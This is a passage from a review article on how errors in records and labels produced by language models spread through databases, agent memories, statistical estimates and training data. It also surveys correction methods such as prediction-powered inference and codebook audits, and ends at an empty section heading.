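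On a benchmark of five million records, chaining matches in this way cut F1 from 0.667 to 0.002. On a smaller set of bibliographic records, where the matcher made few false matches, chaining raised F1 from 0.321 to 0.885. Chaining therefore works well only when the matcher is precise, and can otherwise ruin the results. Pavani and colleagues propose comparing up to three typical records from each cluster before joining them, and blocking the merge if any comparison fails. This kept F1 at 0.667 on the large benchmark. On a set of music records, F1 was only 0.277, compared with 0.540 without chaining, because the matcher was too inaccurate for its checks to be reliable.

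A matcher's contradictions can at least serve as a warning. *TransClean* (2025) reports a test in which 213,000 predicted matches implied another 69,000. When the researchers ran the matcher on the implied matches, it rejected 48,500. Counting these rejections requires no human labels.

Language models also become more likely to accept a wrong match as a cluster of records grows. In *Growing Clusters Lower the Bar*, Han, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave models a record of a French government supplier, along with a company's verified records, and asked whether the new record belonged to that company. They varied only the number of verified records. Qwen2.5-32B wrongly accepted 4.5 percent of records from companies with similar names when it was shown one verified record, and 36.8 percent when it was shown sixteen. The rate rose by 24 percentage points for Claude Sonnet 5 and by 22 for Claude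 Haiku 5.5.

Part of this is useful, since the same Qwen model also went from recognising 18 percent of true matches to 88 percent. But one false merge also makes others more likely. When one of four records in a cluster came from the wrong company, Qwen3-32B accepted 65 percent of that company's other records, compared with 33 percent when the cluster was clean. On Czech and Bulgarian data, where a full address usually identifies the company, cluster size no longer had an effect, but false merges still led to more false merges. To reduce these errors, Han and colleagues used labelled data to set a single acceptance threshold. In a test on easily confused records, five of the models then found 1.3 to 2.1 times as many true matches, with no detectable loss of precision and no extra model calls.

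### Two databases built by extraction

Two projects show which of these errors a careful team can stop. *An autonomous living database for perovskite photovoltaics* (Shabih, Näsström and colleagues, 2026) describes PERLA, a database that updates itself with data on perovskite solar cells, a fast-developing alternative to silicon cells. A program monitors journal feeds, and Claude Sonnet 4 extracts the details of each device. The system has added 7,816 devices from 2,582 papers. In *From Judgments to Issues*, Piccioli, Santin and colleagues (2026) used DeepSeek V3 to split 328,605 Italian tax-court judgments into legal issues, each with its facts, reasoning, outcome and citations, for about \$1,150.

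Both teams enforce a schema and then check the values against the source. PERLA searches each paper for every extracted number and deletes the number if it isn't there. It also uses a law of physics. A solar cell's efficiency in percent must equal

$$\text{efficiency} = \frac{J_{sc} \times V_{oc} \times FF}{100},$$

where $J_{sc}$ is the current density in milliamperes per square centimetre, $V_{oc}$ the voltage and $FF$ a percentage called the fill factor. The program discards a device if the two sides differ by more than 0.2 points. Suppose a paper reports a cell with a current density of 24.0, a voltage of 1.10, a fill factor of 80 and an efficiency of 21.1 percent. If the model takes the voltage of 1.15 from the next cell in the table, the formula gives 22.1 and the program rejects the record. This catches a common error that the number search misses, because 1.15 does appear in the paper.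 It can't catch a model that copies all four numbers from the wrong cell.

Among the extracted records, 99.6 percent pass the physics check, compared with 82.2 percent of those that people had entered in an older database. This is weak evidence of the model's accuracy, because PERLA deletes records that fail. Better evidence comes from 20 papers with expert-reviewed answers, on which the model's precision exceeded 90 percent in every broad category of fields, though it was lower for some individual fields, such as the duration of a processing step (79 percent). Human accuracy is not a demanding standard here, since 13 experts who annotated papers by hand all agreed in only 13 percent of cases.

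PERLA's exclusions are harder to see. To keep out theoretical work, the program rejects any paper whose title or abstract mentions terms such as "machine learning" or "DFT", a method for calculating the properties of materials. The rule excludes even experimental papers that mention such a calculation in the abstract. The program also drops devices with an efficiency of 27.5 percent or more, to keep out cells with several stacked light-absorbing layers. A single-layer cell that reached that figure would be missing from a database that researchers use to follow rising efficiencies. The program found 311 relevant papers over 106 days but could extract data from only the 75 that were open access.

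The court database has a similar gap. Two tax law experts reviewed 50 judgments and confirmed about 94 percent of the issues the model had extracted, but the model had found only 70 to 82 percent of the issues they identified. The team chose this trade-off by prompting the model for the "one or two" main issues. A lawyer who searches the database for precedents still won't know that a relevant ruling is missing.

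The check works well against invented citations, which were the main worry. A program looks for each citation in the judgment, first by its wording, then by its standard identifier, and finally by its number and year. In the 50 judgments, this removed 29 of 31 false citations and cut the share of false citations from 11.7 to 0.9 percent, but it also removed seven valid ones. The two false citations it missed named the wrong court but had a number and year that occurred in the text.

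The check establishes that a citation appears in the judgment, but not that it matters to the issue, and the experts considered only about 73 percent of the remaining citations relevant. Piccioli and colleagues suggest turning the citations into a network and ranking judgments and laws by the links they receive. If the sample is typical, that network would have about 1.5 million links, of which about 13,000 would be invented and 400,000 irrelevant. The irrelevant links could distort the ranking disproportionately if they mostly cite the same routine procedural rules, which would then rise in it. Piccioli and colleagues reply that a network built from the full text would include even more of these links, and they are probably right.

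### Stored outputs as evidence

An error lasts longer when a later model retrieves it as evidence. The approved prescription that supports its own renewal was an invented example of this. The problem is older than language models. NELL, a Carnegie Mellon system that began extracting facts from web pages in 2010, learned new extraction patterns from facts it had already accepted, so early mistakes led to later ones.

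*When Generated Information Returns* (Liu, 2026) measured the effect in a simulation. Four models wrote short articles about twelve facts over five rounds, always from a mixture of accurate and inaccurate sources. In one version, each model also received two articles from the previous round, and in the other it received outside material instead. By the last round, returning the articles had raised the share that contained the complete false claim by 7.3 percentage points and lowered the share that endorsed it by 8.3 points.

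The writers hedged more, but they also repeated more of the false details. A human reader may be better off with "some reports give the date as May" than with a flat falsehood, but an extraction model that fills in a date field has nowhere to put "some reports". Liu also removed the false details from the returned articles, which mostly made little difference because the outside sources kept supplying the error. Most of those sources were made false on purpose, so the simulation probably resembles a contested news story more than a company database.

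AI agents that keep notes on their own work are another case. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (Wang, Panaganti and Zhou, 2026) describes an agent that stores a wrong rule, acts on it, and records what it did. The agent later derives the same wrong rule from those records. Deleting the original rule doesn't help, because the records it shaped are still there.

They compared several designs on simulated tasks. With the model Llama-4-Scout, agents completed 33 percent of household tasks when they kept both rules and records, 43 percent when they kept only rules, and 55 percent when they kept records and discarded each rule after use. The last design also did best in most of the other tests, although with another model, keeping both rules and records was slightly better on science tasks. The evidence that old errors produced new ones is a statistical association between earlier and later rules, so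 some of the gap may have other causes, such as clutter in the prompt.

### Why corrections don't reach every copy

Suppose the insurer discovers that the patient with the diabetic mother does not have diabetes and changes `has_t2d_diagnosis` to false. If the nightly job copies only new rows, the reporting database keeps the old value. A stored count of diabetic members stays one too high until somebody recomputes it, and a spreadsheet that a manager downloaded before the correction still contains the error.

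To find these copies, the insurer needs lineage, a record of each stored value's source and of the later values a program computed from it. Even provenance, the record of the source alone, is often missing. GPTKB 2.0 has none for individual triples, which Hu and colleagues list as a limitation. When a graph does come from documents, *TRIAGE* (2026) notes that developers can prompt the model to output the source passage with each triple.

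Caches, which store earlier answers for reuse, can also repeat an old decision. Once a relation's name has entered GPTKB 2.0, the pipeline links every later use of that name to the same entry without querying the model. For entities, it does this only after the same link has recurred more than 50 times. A check of 100 such cached links found no errors, but a wrong early merge of two relations would affect every later triple that used the name.

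Merges are especially hard to undo. If a program has given all 65 records in the earlier example the same company number, deleting the false link no longer separates them. Someone has to identify which 40 belonged to the first company, then decide where to put the records added since the merge.

Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Become Memories*, tested partial correction by planting a false statement in conversations with small models with long-term memory, then trying to remove it. Restoring the memory eliminated 70 percent of the remaining effect, restoring the conversation eliminated 28 percent, and restoring both eliminated 98 percent. The researchers knew exactly what to restore because they had planted the error. Twelve turns later, the false statement hardly ever appeared in ordinary answers. But when the memory stored each exchange as a separate entry, the error was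 usually still there, so anyone who checked only the answers would have wrongly thought the repair had worked.

Without that knowledge, repair is harder. In *MemDoctor* (2026), a model was told only that its answer was wrong and had to find the fault in its own memory. It located 68 percent of omissions but recovered from only 30 percent, probably because the missing information was no longer in the memory. It recovered from 67 percent of distorted entries.

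Marking a value as wrong helps much less than correcting it. Zhang, Fan and colleagues gave three models tables in which people had marked every critical error, and told the models to correct each error or exclude its row. The marks made little difference to accuracy. Models that could run code scored 39 to 59 points higher on tables that were already repaired than on the marked ones.

The research agent in *A Tale of Two Graphs* changes or deletes a triple when new evidence contradicts it. But seven faulty triples had already guided its searches by then. Correcting a triple doesn't remove the documents those searches found, or run the searches the correct triple would have suggested.

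## Labels used as measurements

Researchers and managers often care more about totals than about any single label, such as the share of news stories that concern crime or the number of complaints after a price rise. Random errors in a numeric field like BMI mostly cancel out in an average, but even random errors in yes-or-no labels usually don't, because false positives and false negatives cancel only if there are equally many of each.

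Suppose a city receives 10,000 letters, 1,000 of which are complaints, and a model labels them with a sensitivity of 90 percent and a specificity of 95 percent. It finds 900 of the complaints but also marks 450 of the 9,000 other letters. The city therefore counts 1,350 complaints, or 13.5 percent of its letters instead of 10 percent, and a third of them are false. In general, if $p$ is the true rate,

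$$\text{observed rate} = \text{sensitivity} \times p + (1 - \text{specificity}) \times (1 - p).$$

In 1978 Rogan and Gladen inverted this formula to correct the results of medical screening tests:

$$p = \frac{\text{observed rate} + \text{specificity} - 1}{\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1}$$

For the letters, this gives 0.085 / 0.85, or 10 percent. The city now has the right total, but it still can't tell which 450 of the 1,350 labels are false.

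The correction requires estimates of sensitivity and specificity from a reference sample. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to judge whether pairs of comments on scientific papers were similar. On 164 pairs with known answers, the model correctly identified 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones, so its specificity was about 97 percent. Because that figure rests on only three errors, the true false positive rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1 to 9 percent. If the model marked 8 percent of the pairs in a large collection as similar, the corrected share of similar pairs could be anywhere from zero to about 8 percent.

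*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends the same correction for models that grade other models' answers, but the correction can produce impossible results. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), specificity for one film catalogue depended on three labelled cases, and three of the four corrected rates fell below zero. In *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (2026), 30 of 35 corrected accuracies exceeded 100 percent, nearly all by more than chance could explain. The correction also can't help when a model finds nothing, because the formula turns an observed rate of zero into zero or less. In one batch of conversations in *Catching One in Five* (2026), the model flagged no defects and human reviewers confirmed 23.

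### When errors differ between groups

Most studies compare groups, and one might hope that the errors would then cancel. Suppose the letters come from two districts with true complaint rates of 10 and 20 percent. If the model is equally accurate in both, the gap shrinks but keeps its direction. But suppose people in district A write more bluntly, and the model mistakes some of their blunt requests for complaints, so that its specificity there is only 85 percent:

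| | District A | District B | B minus A |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| True rate | 10% | 20% | 10 points |
| Observed, equal specificity | 13.5% | 22% | 8.5 points |
| Observed, specificity of 85% in A | 22.5% | 22% | −0.5 points |

District A now appears to complain slightly more than district B, although its true rate is half as high. If both districts send the same number of letters, the model still labels about 90 percent of the letters correctly.

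Crayton (2026), in *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer*, gives a simple way to calculate the error in a measured gap between groups. Each group's false negatives are subtracted from its false positives, both as shares of all its cases, and the gap's error is the difference between the two results. District A's result is 13.5 − 1 = 12.5 points and district B's is 4 − 2 = 2 points, so the error in the gap is 10.5 points. Equal sensitivity and specificity across groups don't make this error zero, because groups with different true rates have different shares of positive and negative cases that can be mislabeled.

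Crayton found such a distortion in a study of how models answer questions about films, cities and scientists that don't exist. The study compared follow-up prompts, using an automatic scorer to label whether each answer made an unsupported claim. On 288 answers, the scorer's F1 was 0.916. Its false positive rate ranged from 2.6 to 33.3 percent across the six prompts, although these rates are rough because each rests on 38 or fewer answers. In a separate test on 300 matched cases, a prompt expressing certainty raised unsupported claims by 9.3 points over a neutral one according to the scorer's labels, but by 2.3 points according to the reference labels, an increase that could easily be chance. Another language model supplied those reference labels, so errors in them may account for some of the discrepancy.

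Yang and Wang (2026), in *Benchmark Illusion*, simulated a drug study with 10,000 patients and found that an annotator who made random errors distorted the result less than two more accurate annotators who made systematic ones. Each annotator read the patients' notes and recorded who had an adverse reaction. The drug's true effect was to multiply the odds of a reaction by about 2.7. The annotator with random errors was 85 percent accurate, and the estimate was about 1.9. The other two were 94 percent accurate. One missed a quarter of the reactions among treated patients and almost none among untreated patients, which lowered the estimate to about 1.4. The other missed reactions mostly in the untreated group, which raised it to about 4.2.

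Yang and Wang chose those error patterns, so the simulation can't show how common they are. But they also reran the analyses of two published studies with labels from eight models. The first study was a trial of a literacy programme with 5,494 young pupils. The programme's effect size was 0.44 when trained raters scored the pupils' essays, and between 0.19 and 0.35 when the models scored them. The model whose scores agreed best with the raters' did not produce the effect size closest to the original.

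The second study tested whether Russian state television credits officials with good economic news more often than it blames them for bad news. Labels from paid online workers indicated that it does. Labels from some models gave the same result, but those from two of the eight models gave the opposite result. The workers may have made mistakes too, but the models can't all be right.

### Large language model hacking

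*Large Language Model Hacking* (Baumann, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) is the largest test of how often model labels lead to wrong conclusions. Its title is based on "p-hacking", which means trying many analyses until one gives a statistically significant result. Baumann and colleagues use their term for any choice of model, prompt or settings that leads to a wrong conclusion, whether or not the researcher intended it.

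The researchers collected 37 labelling tasks, such as detecting misinformation or sorting political texts by topic, from 21 published social science datasets. Eighteen models, each with five to seven prompts per task, produced 13 million labels. The researchers then tested 2,361 hypotheses that each compared two groups of texts, such as whether Conservative manifestos in Britain contain more right-wing economic statements than Labour ones. They tested each hypothesis once with the human labels and again with every set of model labels. They counted a conclusion as wrong if the model labels showed a significant difference where the human labels showed none, missed a significant difference, or reversed its direction.

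| Source of labels | False positives | Missed effects | Reversed effects | Overall risk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 26% | 32% | 4% | 31% |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion parameters | 26% | 32% | 5% | 32% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 29% | 37% | 7% | 37% |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion parameters | 26% | 59% | 16% | 50% |
| Random labels | 8% | 93% | 4% | 53% |

The overall risk of 31 percent for the best models is an average of the false positive rate among hypotheses with no real difference and the rate of missed or reversed effects among hypotheses with a real difference. A researcher who mostly tests real effects would be wrong somewhat more often. Even when GPT-4o's labels led to the right conclusion about a real effect, the estimated effect size was off by about 40 percent on average.

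Some of these errors are mild. The human labels give only an estimate of the true effect. A result also counts as wrong even if it only moves from just inside the usual significance threshold to just outside it. Baumann and colleagues acknowledge this and report that their estimates hold up in several checks. Errors were most frequent near the threshold, where the rate approached 70 percent, but were also common far from it.

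Wrong conclusions were hard to predict. A statistical model using everything the researchers measured explained only 15 percent of the variation. Of that 15 percent, more than half came from whether the original analysis had found a significant difference, 21 percent from the task, 10 percent from the distance to the significance threshold, and 8 percent from the model's F1 score on the task. Prompt style accounted for less than 1 percent. On one task with 489 essays, some labels had an F1 of 93 percent but led to wrong conclusions half the time.

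Agreement among human annotators didn't predict the risk either, so a task that people find easy isn't necessarily safe to give to a model. The study's design may partly explain this result, because the researchers had removed texts on which annotators disagreed.

The study's models are now old. GPT-4o, Llama 3, Qwen 2.5, Qwen 3 and Gemma 3 all date from 2024 or the first half of 2025. The researchers limited each answer to 20 tokens, which left no room for reasoning. Current models with room to reason would probably do better, but labels from newer models don't always give more accurate measurements. In *Beyond Hard Labels*, Wang and Li (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Sonnet 5 and Qwen3-32B, which was also in the earlier study, all without reasoning. They used the labels to estimate differences between groups of texts. On hate speech, the estimates were typically off by 3.3 points with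 Qwen's labels, 4.9 with Luna's and 5.5 with Sonnet's. On protest events, the three models were about equally accurate.

### Choosing a model to get a result

The same experiment shows how easily a dishonest researcher could exploit these differences. For 94 percent of the hypotheses with no real difference, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a significant one. For 98 percent of the real effects, at least one combination hid the effect, and for 68 percent at least one reversed it. These figures are less surprising given that there were at least 90 combinations to try, but even with only the seven best models, false positives were possible for 70 percent of the hypotheses.

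A reader would have trouble detecting that the researcher chose the prompt because of the result it gave. The published prompt looks reasonable, and replay would confirm the result.

Scientists usually guard against p-hacking by preregistration, publishing their analysis plan before they collect data. This doesn't work well with a language model, because a researcher can test a hundred prompts in private and then preregister the best one. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligorić and Shah, 2026) suggests preregistering the prompt and then running it on the first suitable model released afterwards.

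The tests used 20 models and two questions with known answers. One was how many peer reviews from 2020 were written by AI, when no public chatbot existed to write them. The other was whether people ate less on the second of two ordinary days, which happens about half the time. When a set-up produced a false effect on one model, it did not produce one on the next in 74 percent of cases for the first question and 73 percent for the second. In a preregistered test, six of seven false effects disappeared on the next model.

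Many of these false effects were small. On the food question, a set-up counted as successful if the model chose the second day 53 percent of the time, though a sample of that size would need 59 percent for statistical significance. Effects that small would often disappear anyway. The method also does not address unintentional errors that successive models share, such as reading blunt requests as complaints.

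### Correcting an estimate with a reference sample

A more direct remedy is to have people label a random sample and use it to measure and remove the model's error. The simplest version is prediction-powered inference, which Song, Kluger and colleagues (2026) explain in *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference*. If $\hat{Y}_i$ is the model's label for case $i$, $Y_i$ the human label, $N$ the number of cases and $n$ the size of the reference sample, the corrected rate is

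$$\hat{\theta} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{\text{all cases}} \hat{Y}_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{\text{sample}} (Y_i - \hat{Y}_i).$$

In the city's case, the steps are:

1. The model labels all 10,000 letters and marks 13.5 percent as complaints.
2. People label a random 400 of them without seeing the model's answers, since suggestions can sway annotators.
3. In this sample, people find 42 complaints (10.5 percent) and the model marks 56 letters (14 percent), so the model overcounts by 3.5 points.
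4. The city subtracts 3.5 from 13.5 and gets 10 percent.

The 400 human labels alone would have given an estimate of 10.5 percent, with a margin of error of about 2.9 points. The corrected estimate has a margin of about 2.4 points, and the city would need about 600 human labels to match that using human labels alone. The Rogan-Gladen correction has a margin of about 2.7 points on the same sample. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that prediction-powered inference is more precise than the Rogan-Gladen correction in large samples. Prediction-powered inference also avoids dividing by a number that may be close to zero.

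The correction doesn't require the model to be accurate. If the model marked half of all letters as complaints, the sample would reveal the excess and the estimate would still be right on average. But bad labels add noise, which can make the estimate less precise than one based on the human labels alone. Newer versions avoid this by giving the model's labels less weight when they are less informative.

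The reference sample must represent the cases the study is about. Reviewers like to check difficult cases, which helps them find errors but gives a poor estimate of how common errors are. Crayton's scorer had an F1 of 0.67 on a sample rich in hard cases and 0.92 on a balanced one. Song and colleagues also warn against using the same labels to train a model and to correct it, because the errors then look too small. A researcher makes much the same mistake by rewriting a prompt until the model agrees with the reference sample and then using that sample for the correction.

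Studies that relate labels to other facts, such as the district or the author's party, often use design-based supervised learning, which Egami, Hinck and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference*. The researcher draws the reference sample with known probabilities and can choose, for instance, to sample one district more heavily. A second, simpler model then learns from the sample to predict the human label from the language model's label and other facts about the text. The researcher makes each prediction with a version of this model that didn't train on the text in question. Every text then gets a corrected value,

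$$\tilde{Y}_i = g_i + \frac{R_i}{\pi_i}(Y_i - g_i),$$

where $g_i$ is the prediction, $\pi_i$ the probability that the text enters the sample, and $R_i$ is 1 if it did and 0 if not. The final analysis uses these values in place of labels.

The corrected values look strange. Suppose the city samples one letter in a hundred, and the second model predicts 0.8 for a sampled letter that an expert says is not a complaint. The letter's corrected value is 0.8 − 0.8/0.01 = −79.2. If 99 similar letters outside the sample each keep their value of 0.8, they add up to 79.2, so the one expert label brings the total for all hundred letters to zero complaints.

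A value of −79.2 doesn't help anyone decide what to do with that one letter. Both methods correct totals and comparisons but leave the stored labels unchanged. An insurer could use either method to estimate how many of its members have diabetes, but the patient with the diabetic mother would still have a false diagnosis on file. Egami and colleagues say their method isn't meant for studies that need the right label for each document.

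Correcting model labels with expert labels can make group statistics much more accurate. In a simulation by Egami and colleagues with labels that were 90 percent accurate, 95-percent confidence intervals contained the true value only 40 percent of the time. On a real dataset about misinformation, a model that was 78 percent accurate gave a rate that was off by 9 points. With 100 expert labels, the correction removed almost all of this bias, and its typical error was 4.3 points, compared with 5.0 for the expert labels alone. On a dataset about toxic language, where the model was only 57 percent accurate, the correction was barely better than the expert labels alone.

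### The cost in missed effects

Corrected estimates are less precise than uncorrected ones appear to be. Suppose each district sends 5,000 letters, people check 200 from each, and the model is equally accurate in both districts. The margin of error is about 1.5 points for the uncorrected gap between the districts and about 5 points for the corrected gap. If the true gap is 4 points, the uncorrected analysis will usually detect it, but the corrected analysis will miss it more often than not. However, if the true rates are both 10 percent and the model's specificity is 85 percent in district A, the uncorrected analysis will show a 9-point gap that doesn't exist.

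Baumann and colleagues found this trade-off in their data. With 100 human labels and no model labels, about 10 percent of the hypotheses without a real difference produced a false positive. With model labels, alone or mixed with some human ones, the rate was 30 to 38 percent. They describe this as 100 human labels outperforming 100,000 model labels, though they used at most 10,000 texts for any one task.

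The comparison makes small samples look better than they are, because they seldom produce a significant result of any kind. Random labels had even fewer false positives, 8 percent, because they hardly ever produced a significant result. Design-based supervised learning and a related method also reduced false positives, but their rate of missed real effects was up to 60 percentage points higher than that of an uncorrected mixture of human and model labels. With 1,000 human labels and no model labels, the overall risk was about 20 percent, lower than with any method that used a model. On this evidence, a researcher who can afford 1,000 human labels may not need the model.

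Wang and Li's results are more favorable to using a model. They compared estimates corrected with design-based supervised learning with estimates from the same number of human labels alone, for three models on three datasets, with 300 to 500 human judgments each. The correction reduced the typical error in all nine cases, by 8 to 21 percent. To get the same improvement without a model, a researcher would need roughly 20 to 60 percent more human labels. The two studies don't quite contradict each other, because Wang and Li measured the size of the error, while Baumann and colleagues counted wrong conclusions about statistical significance.

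Wang and Li also kept the probabilities that a model assigned to each label instead of only the most likely label. This improved the corrected estimates in all nine cases, by 3 to 21 percent with a method like prediction-powered inference and by 1 to 4 percent with design-based supervised learning. So the probabilities that a parser discards can be useful if someone also collects human labels. Without human labels, the probabilities helped in only five of the nine cases.

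In the protest data, the uncorrected estimates were closer to the truth than the corrected ones for all three models. The models' systematic errors were smaller than the random error from a sample of 450 human labels. A researcher couldn't have known that without checking, and adding more texts wouldn't have reduced the systematic error.

### When the instructions are at fault

All these corrections assume that the human labels are right. In *When F1 Is Not Enough*, Tai and Li (2026) ask what has gone wrong when a model's label differs from a human's. They examine codebooks, the written instructions for what each label means and when to use it.

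The audit starts with the labels on which the model does worst and the pairs it confuses most often. For each label or pair, a researcher reads five to ten of the disputed texts and decides between four explanations. If the codebook clearly supports the human label, the model made an error. If it clearly supports the model's label, or if similar texts have different human labels, the human labels are at fault. If the instructions are vague or contradictory, the researcher rewrites them. If settling the disagreement would require a new decision about what the category means, the researcher records the problem but leaves the wording alone. Finally, the researcher tests any new wording on texts not used in the diagnosis.

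Tai and Li tried this on two published codebooks with the model Llama 3.3. The first sorts news reports of political violence in Pakistan into twelve categories. The model put only 42 percent of the reports labelled "other" in that category and classified 30 percent of them as assassinations. The codebook defined "other" mainly as whatever fitted nowhere else. The model had also followed a bad instruction in the codebook, which was to record an assassination when "a body is found with bullet wounds", without requiring any sign that the killer had chosen the victim deliberately.

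The human labels had faults too. Annotators had labeled some reports of security forces destroying suspected militants' houses as attacks on civilians and nearly identical reports as attacks on armed groups, so no model could match both. Tai and Li left that part of the codebook unchanged because rewriting it to raise the score would have hidden the inconsistency.

The second codebook covers politicians' statements about European summits. One passage classed statements about what Europe "must" or "should" do as purely descriptive, while another allowed them to count as credit claiming. The model used "descriptive" too often. It gave that label to 70 statements, and human coders gave 29 of them a different one.

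New wording modestly improved the labels on fresh texts. F1 rose from 0.43 to 0.54 for "other" in the first codebook and from 0.59 to 0.65 for shared credit in the second. The score for riots also improved, although their definition hadn't changed, because the model put fewer riots under "other". Some changes helped only one model. A revision based on the errors of another model, Gemma 4, improved Gemma's labels for shared credit but made Llama's worse. An organisation that switches models may therefore need to test its instructions again.

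The original annotators of the summit statements may have coped with the contradiction because they had training and could discuss hard cases. Their agreement reached 0.78 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. When other people worked from the published codebook alone, agreement was about 0.43. The original team apparently never wrote down some of its rules, so a model never had access to them.

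Higher scores after a revision show only that the model reproduces the human labels better. Tai and Li didn't ask new annotators to apply the revised codebooks, so it isn't clear whether the changes also help people. The evidence for each diagnosis is also weak, since it depends on one reading of a few texts.

The codebook's faults carry over into any corrected statistic. If annotators follow the old rule and record unexplained killings as assassinations, the reference sample will overcount assassinations. If a model then counts only the deliberate killings, prediction-powered inference would treat the difference as the model's error and raise its correct total to match the annotators' wrong one. The margin of error wouldn't reveal the problem, because it covers only sampling error.

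## Labels used to train and test models

Labels also serve as training data. An organisation that has used a large model to label 100,000 letters may use those labels to train a smaller, cheaper model for next year's letters. Training adjusts the small model to bring its predictions closer to the stored labels, so a wrong label pushes it towards a wrong answer. Whether the finished model gives that answer depends mostly on whether the errors have a pattern.

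### Random errors in training labels

Angluin and Laird worked out the standard result on random errors in 1988. Suppose chance flips each yes-or-no label with the same probability $\eta$, which is less than one half. A classifier with a true error rate of $e$ disagrees with a label either because the classifier is wrong and the label is right, or the reverse. Together these give

$$\text{disagreement} = e(1-\eta) + (1-e)\eta = \eta + (1-2\eta)\,e.$$

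If 20 percent of the labels are wrong, a classifier with a true error rate of 5 percent disagrees with 23 percent of them, and one with an error rate of 10 percent disagrees with 26 percent. Training still favours the better classifier, but the gap has shrunk from five points to three and takes more data to detect. *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (2026) derives a bound in which the number of examples needed grows with $1/(1-2\eta)^2$, where $\eta$ is the fraction of labels that are wrong. Compared with clean labels, 20 percent noise requires about 2.8 times as many examples under this bound, and 40 percent noise requires 25 times as many.

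Neural networks can tolerate far more label noise when there are many possible labels. Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, trained a network to recognise handwritten digits after adding 100 randomly labelled examples for every correct one, and it still got more than 90 percent right. The correct digit was still the most common label, because a random label is right a tenth of the time. Of every 101 labels, about 11 were right and about 10 named each wrong digit. Priebe, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise*, proved that with $K$ classes and unlimited data, certain networks reach the best possible accuracy as long as the noise stays below $(K-1)/K$, or 90 percent for ten digits.

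Both proofs assume completely random errors, but training can also work when the errors have a mild pattern. Rolnick and colleagues still got good results when the wrong labels favoured classes that are easy to confuse with the right one. The error rate can also differ between cases, since some are harder to label. But the right label must remain the most likely one for each kind of case. In the earlier insurance example, every chart that mentioned a diabetic parent received a false diagnosis of diabetes. A model trained on those labels would learn that a patient with a diabetic parent has diabetes, and more charts of the same kind would reinforce the mistake. Its predictions would also match the labels almost perfectly, so it would appear highly accurate on a test set from the same source.

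Deliberate tampering is even worse. Kearns and Li proved that if an opponent can replace a share $\varepsilon/(1+\varepsilon)$ of the training examples, no method can guarantee an error rate below $\varepsilon$. For example, no method can guarantee less than 5 percent error if the opponent can replace about 4.8 percent of the examples.

Errors in language models' labels follow patterns, and small models trained on those labels do much worse than they do with clean ones. In *Error-Type-Aware Loss Reweighting for Robust Named Entity Recognition with Noisy LLM Labels*, Merdjanovska, Golde and Akbik (2026) had large models mark names of people, places, diseases and so on in four collections of text. On one collection, a prompted large model had an F1 score of 66.2, and a small model trained on the large model's labels scored 65.5. The small model scored 82.0 when trained on clean labels. Clean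 labels raised its score by 9 to 14 points on the other three collections. Some of the gap may arise because the clean training labels and the test labels share conventions, such as whether a title is part of a name.

Another method skipped some of the labels that differed from the small model's predictions during training. The best versions gained only 0.8 to 2.0 points on average with one of the small models. That fits the theory, because once a model has learned a systematic error, its predictions match the wrong labels.

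### Chest X-rays

In 2017, researchers at the US National Institutes of Health released ChestX-ray14, a collection of more than 100,000 chest X-rays labeled for 14 conditions. Software had produced the labels by searching radiologists' reports, and developers used the labels as ground truth to train and test programs that read the images.

The radiologist Oakden-Rayner looked through the images later that year and argued that many labels didn't match them. Some correct labels were also a problem, because many patients labelled with pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, already had a chest tube to treat it. A program could score well by recognising the tube but miss the untreated patients, who need the diagnosis most.

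Two other large collections, MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert, also took their labels from radiologists' reports. In *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), two experts rechecked 120 images from each collection and disagreed with the labels on 49 to 61 of them. The sample is too small to establish either collection's error rate, but it shows where the errors came from. In MIMIC-CXR, at least one expert disagreed with the label on 71 images, and the original report matched the expert's reading on 61 of these. In CheXpert, the report matched the expert's reading on 64 of 70 such images. The radiologists had mostly written the right answer, and the software that extracted the labels had misread it, often by mishandling a negation such as "no sign of pneumonia".

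*Can Modern NLP Systems Reliably Annotate Chest Radiography Exams?* (2025) describes the labelling program for CheXpert as a set of hand-written rules, and its successor, CheXbert, as a small language model that improved on them. Both programs can mark a finding as uncertain, which a Boolean field can't do. According to *ChestPheNoT* (2026), CheXbert was trained partly on the rules' output, and a later program, CheX-GPT, was trained on labels written by a large language model. Neither CheXbert nor CheX-GPT returns the passage that supports a label, so a reviewer has to reread the report to check it.

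Large models now seem to read such reports better than the older software did. *Large Language Model-Assisted Cleaning of Report-Derived Labels* (Yamagishi, 2026) compared GPT-5.4's labels with the existing labels for a collection of chest CT scans. The two sets agreed on 96.4 percent of about 440,000 labels. Radiologists reviewed 97 of the disagreements and sided with GPT-5.4 in 72. If those 97 are typical, the existing labels contain roughly 12,000 errors that GPT-5.4 avoided, and GPT-5.4 made roughly 4,000 new ones. The comparison doesn't detect errors that appear in both sets.

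Those shared errors matter when one automatic labeller checks another. *Multimodal Error Detection in Chest X-ray Reports* (2026) warns that agreement between its two labellers doesn't make their labels a clinical ground truth, particularly because one was instructed to follow the other's conventions. In *Comparative Evaluation of Generative AI Models for Chest Radiograph Report Generation* (2025), a language model labelled reports for 76 kinds of abnormality, and a smaller model trained on those labels then helped score reports written by other AI systems. If the language model misreads a phrase, an AI system that uses the phrase correctly may lose points for it.

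### Wrong answers in the key

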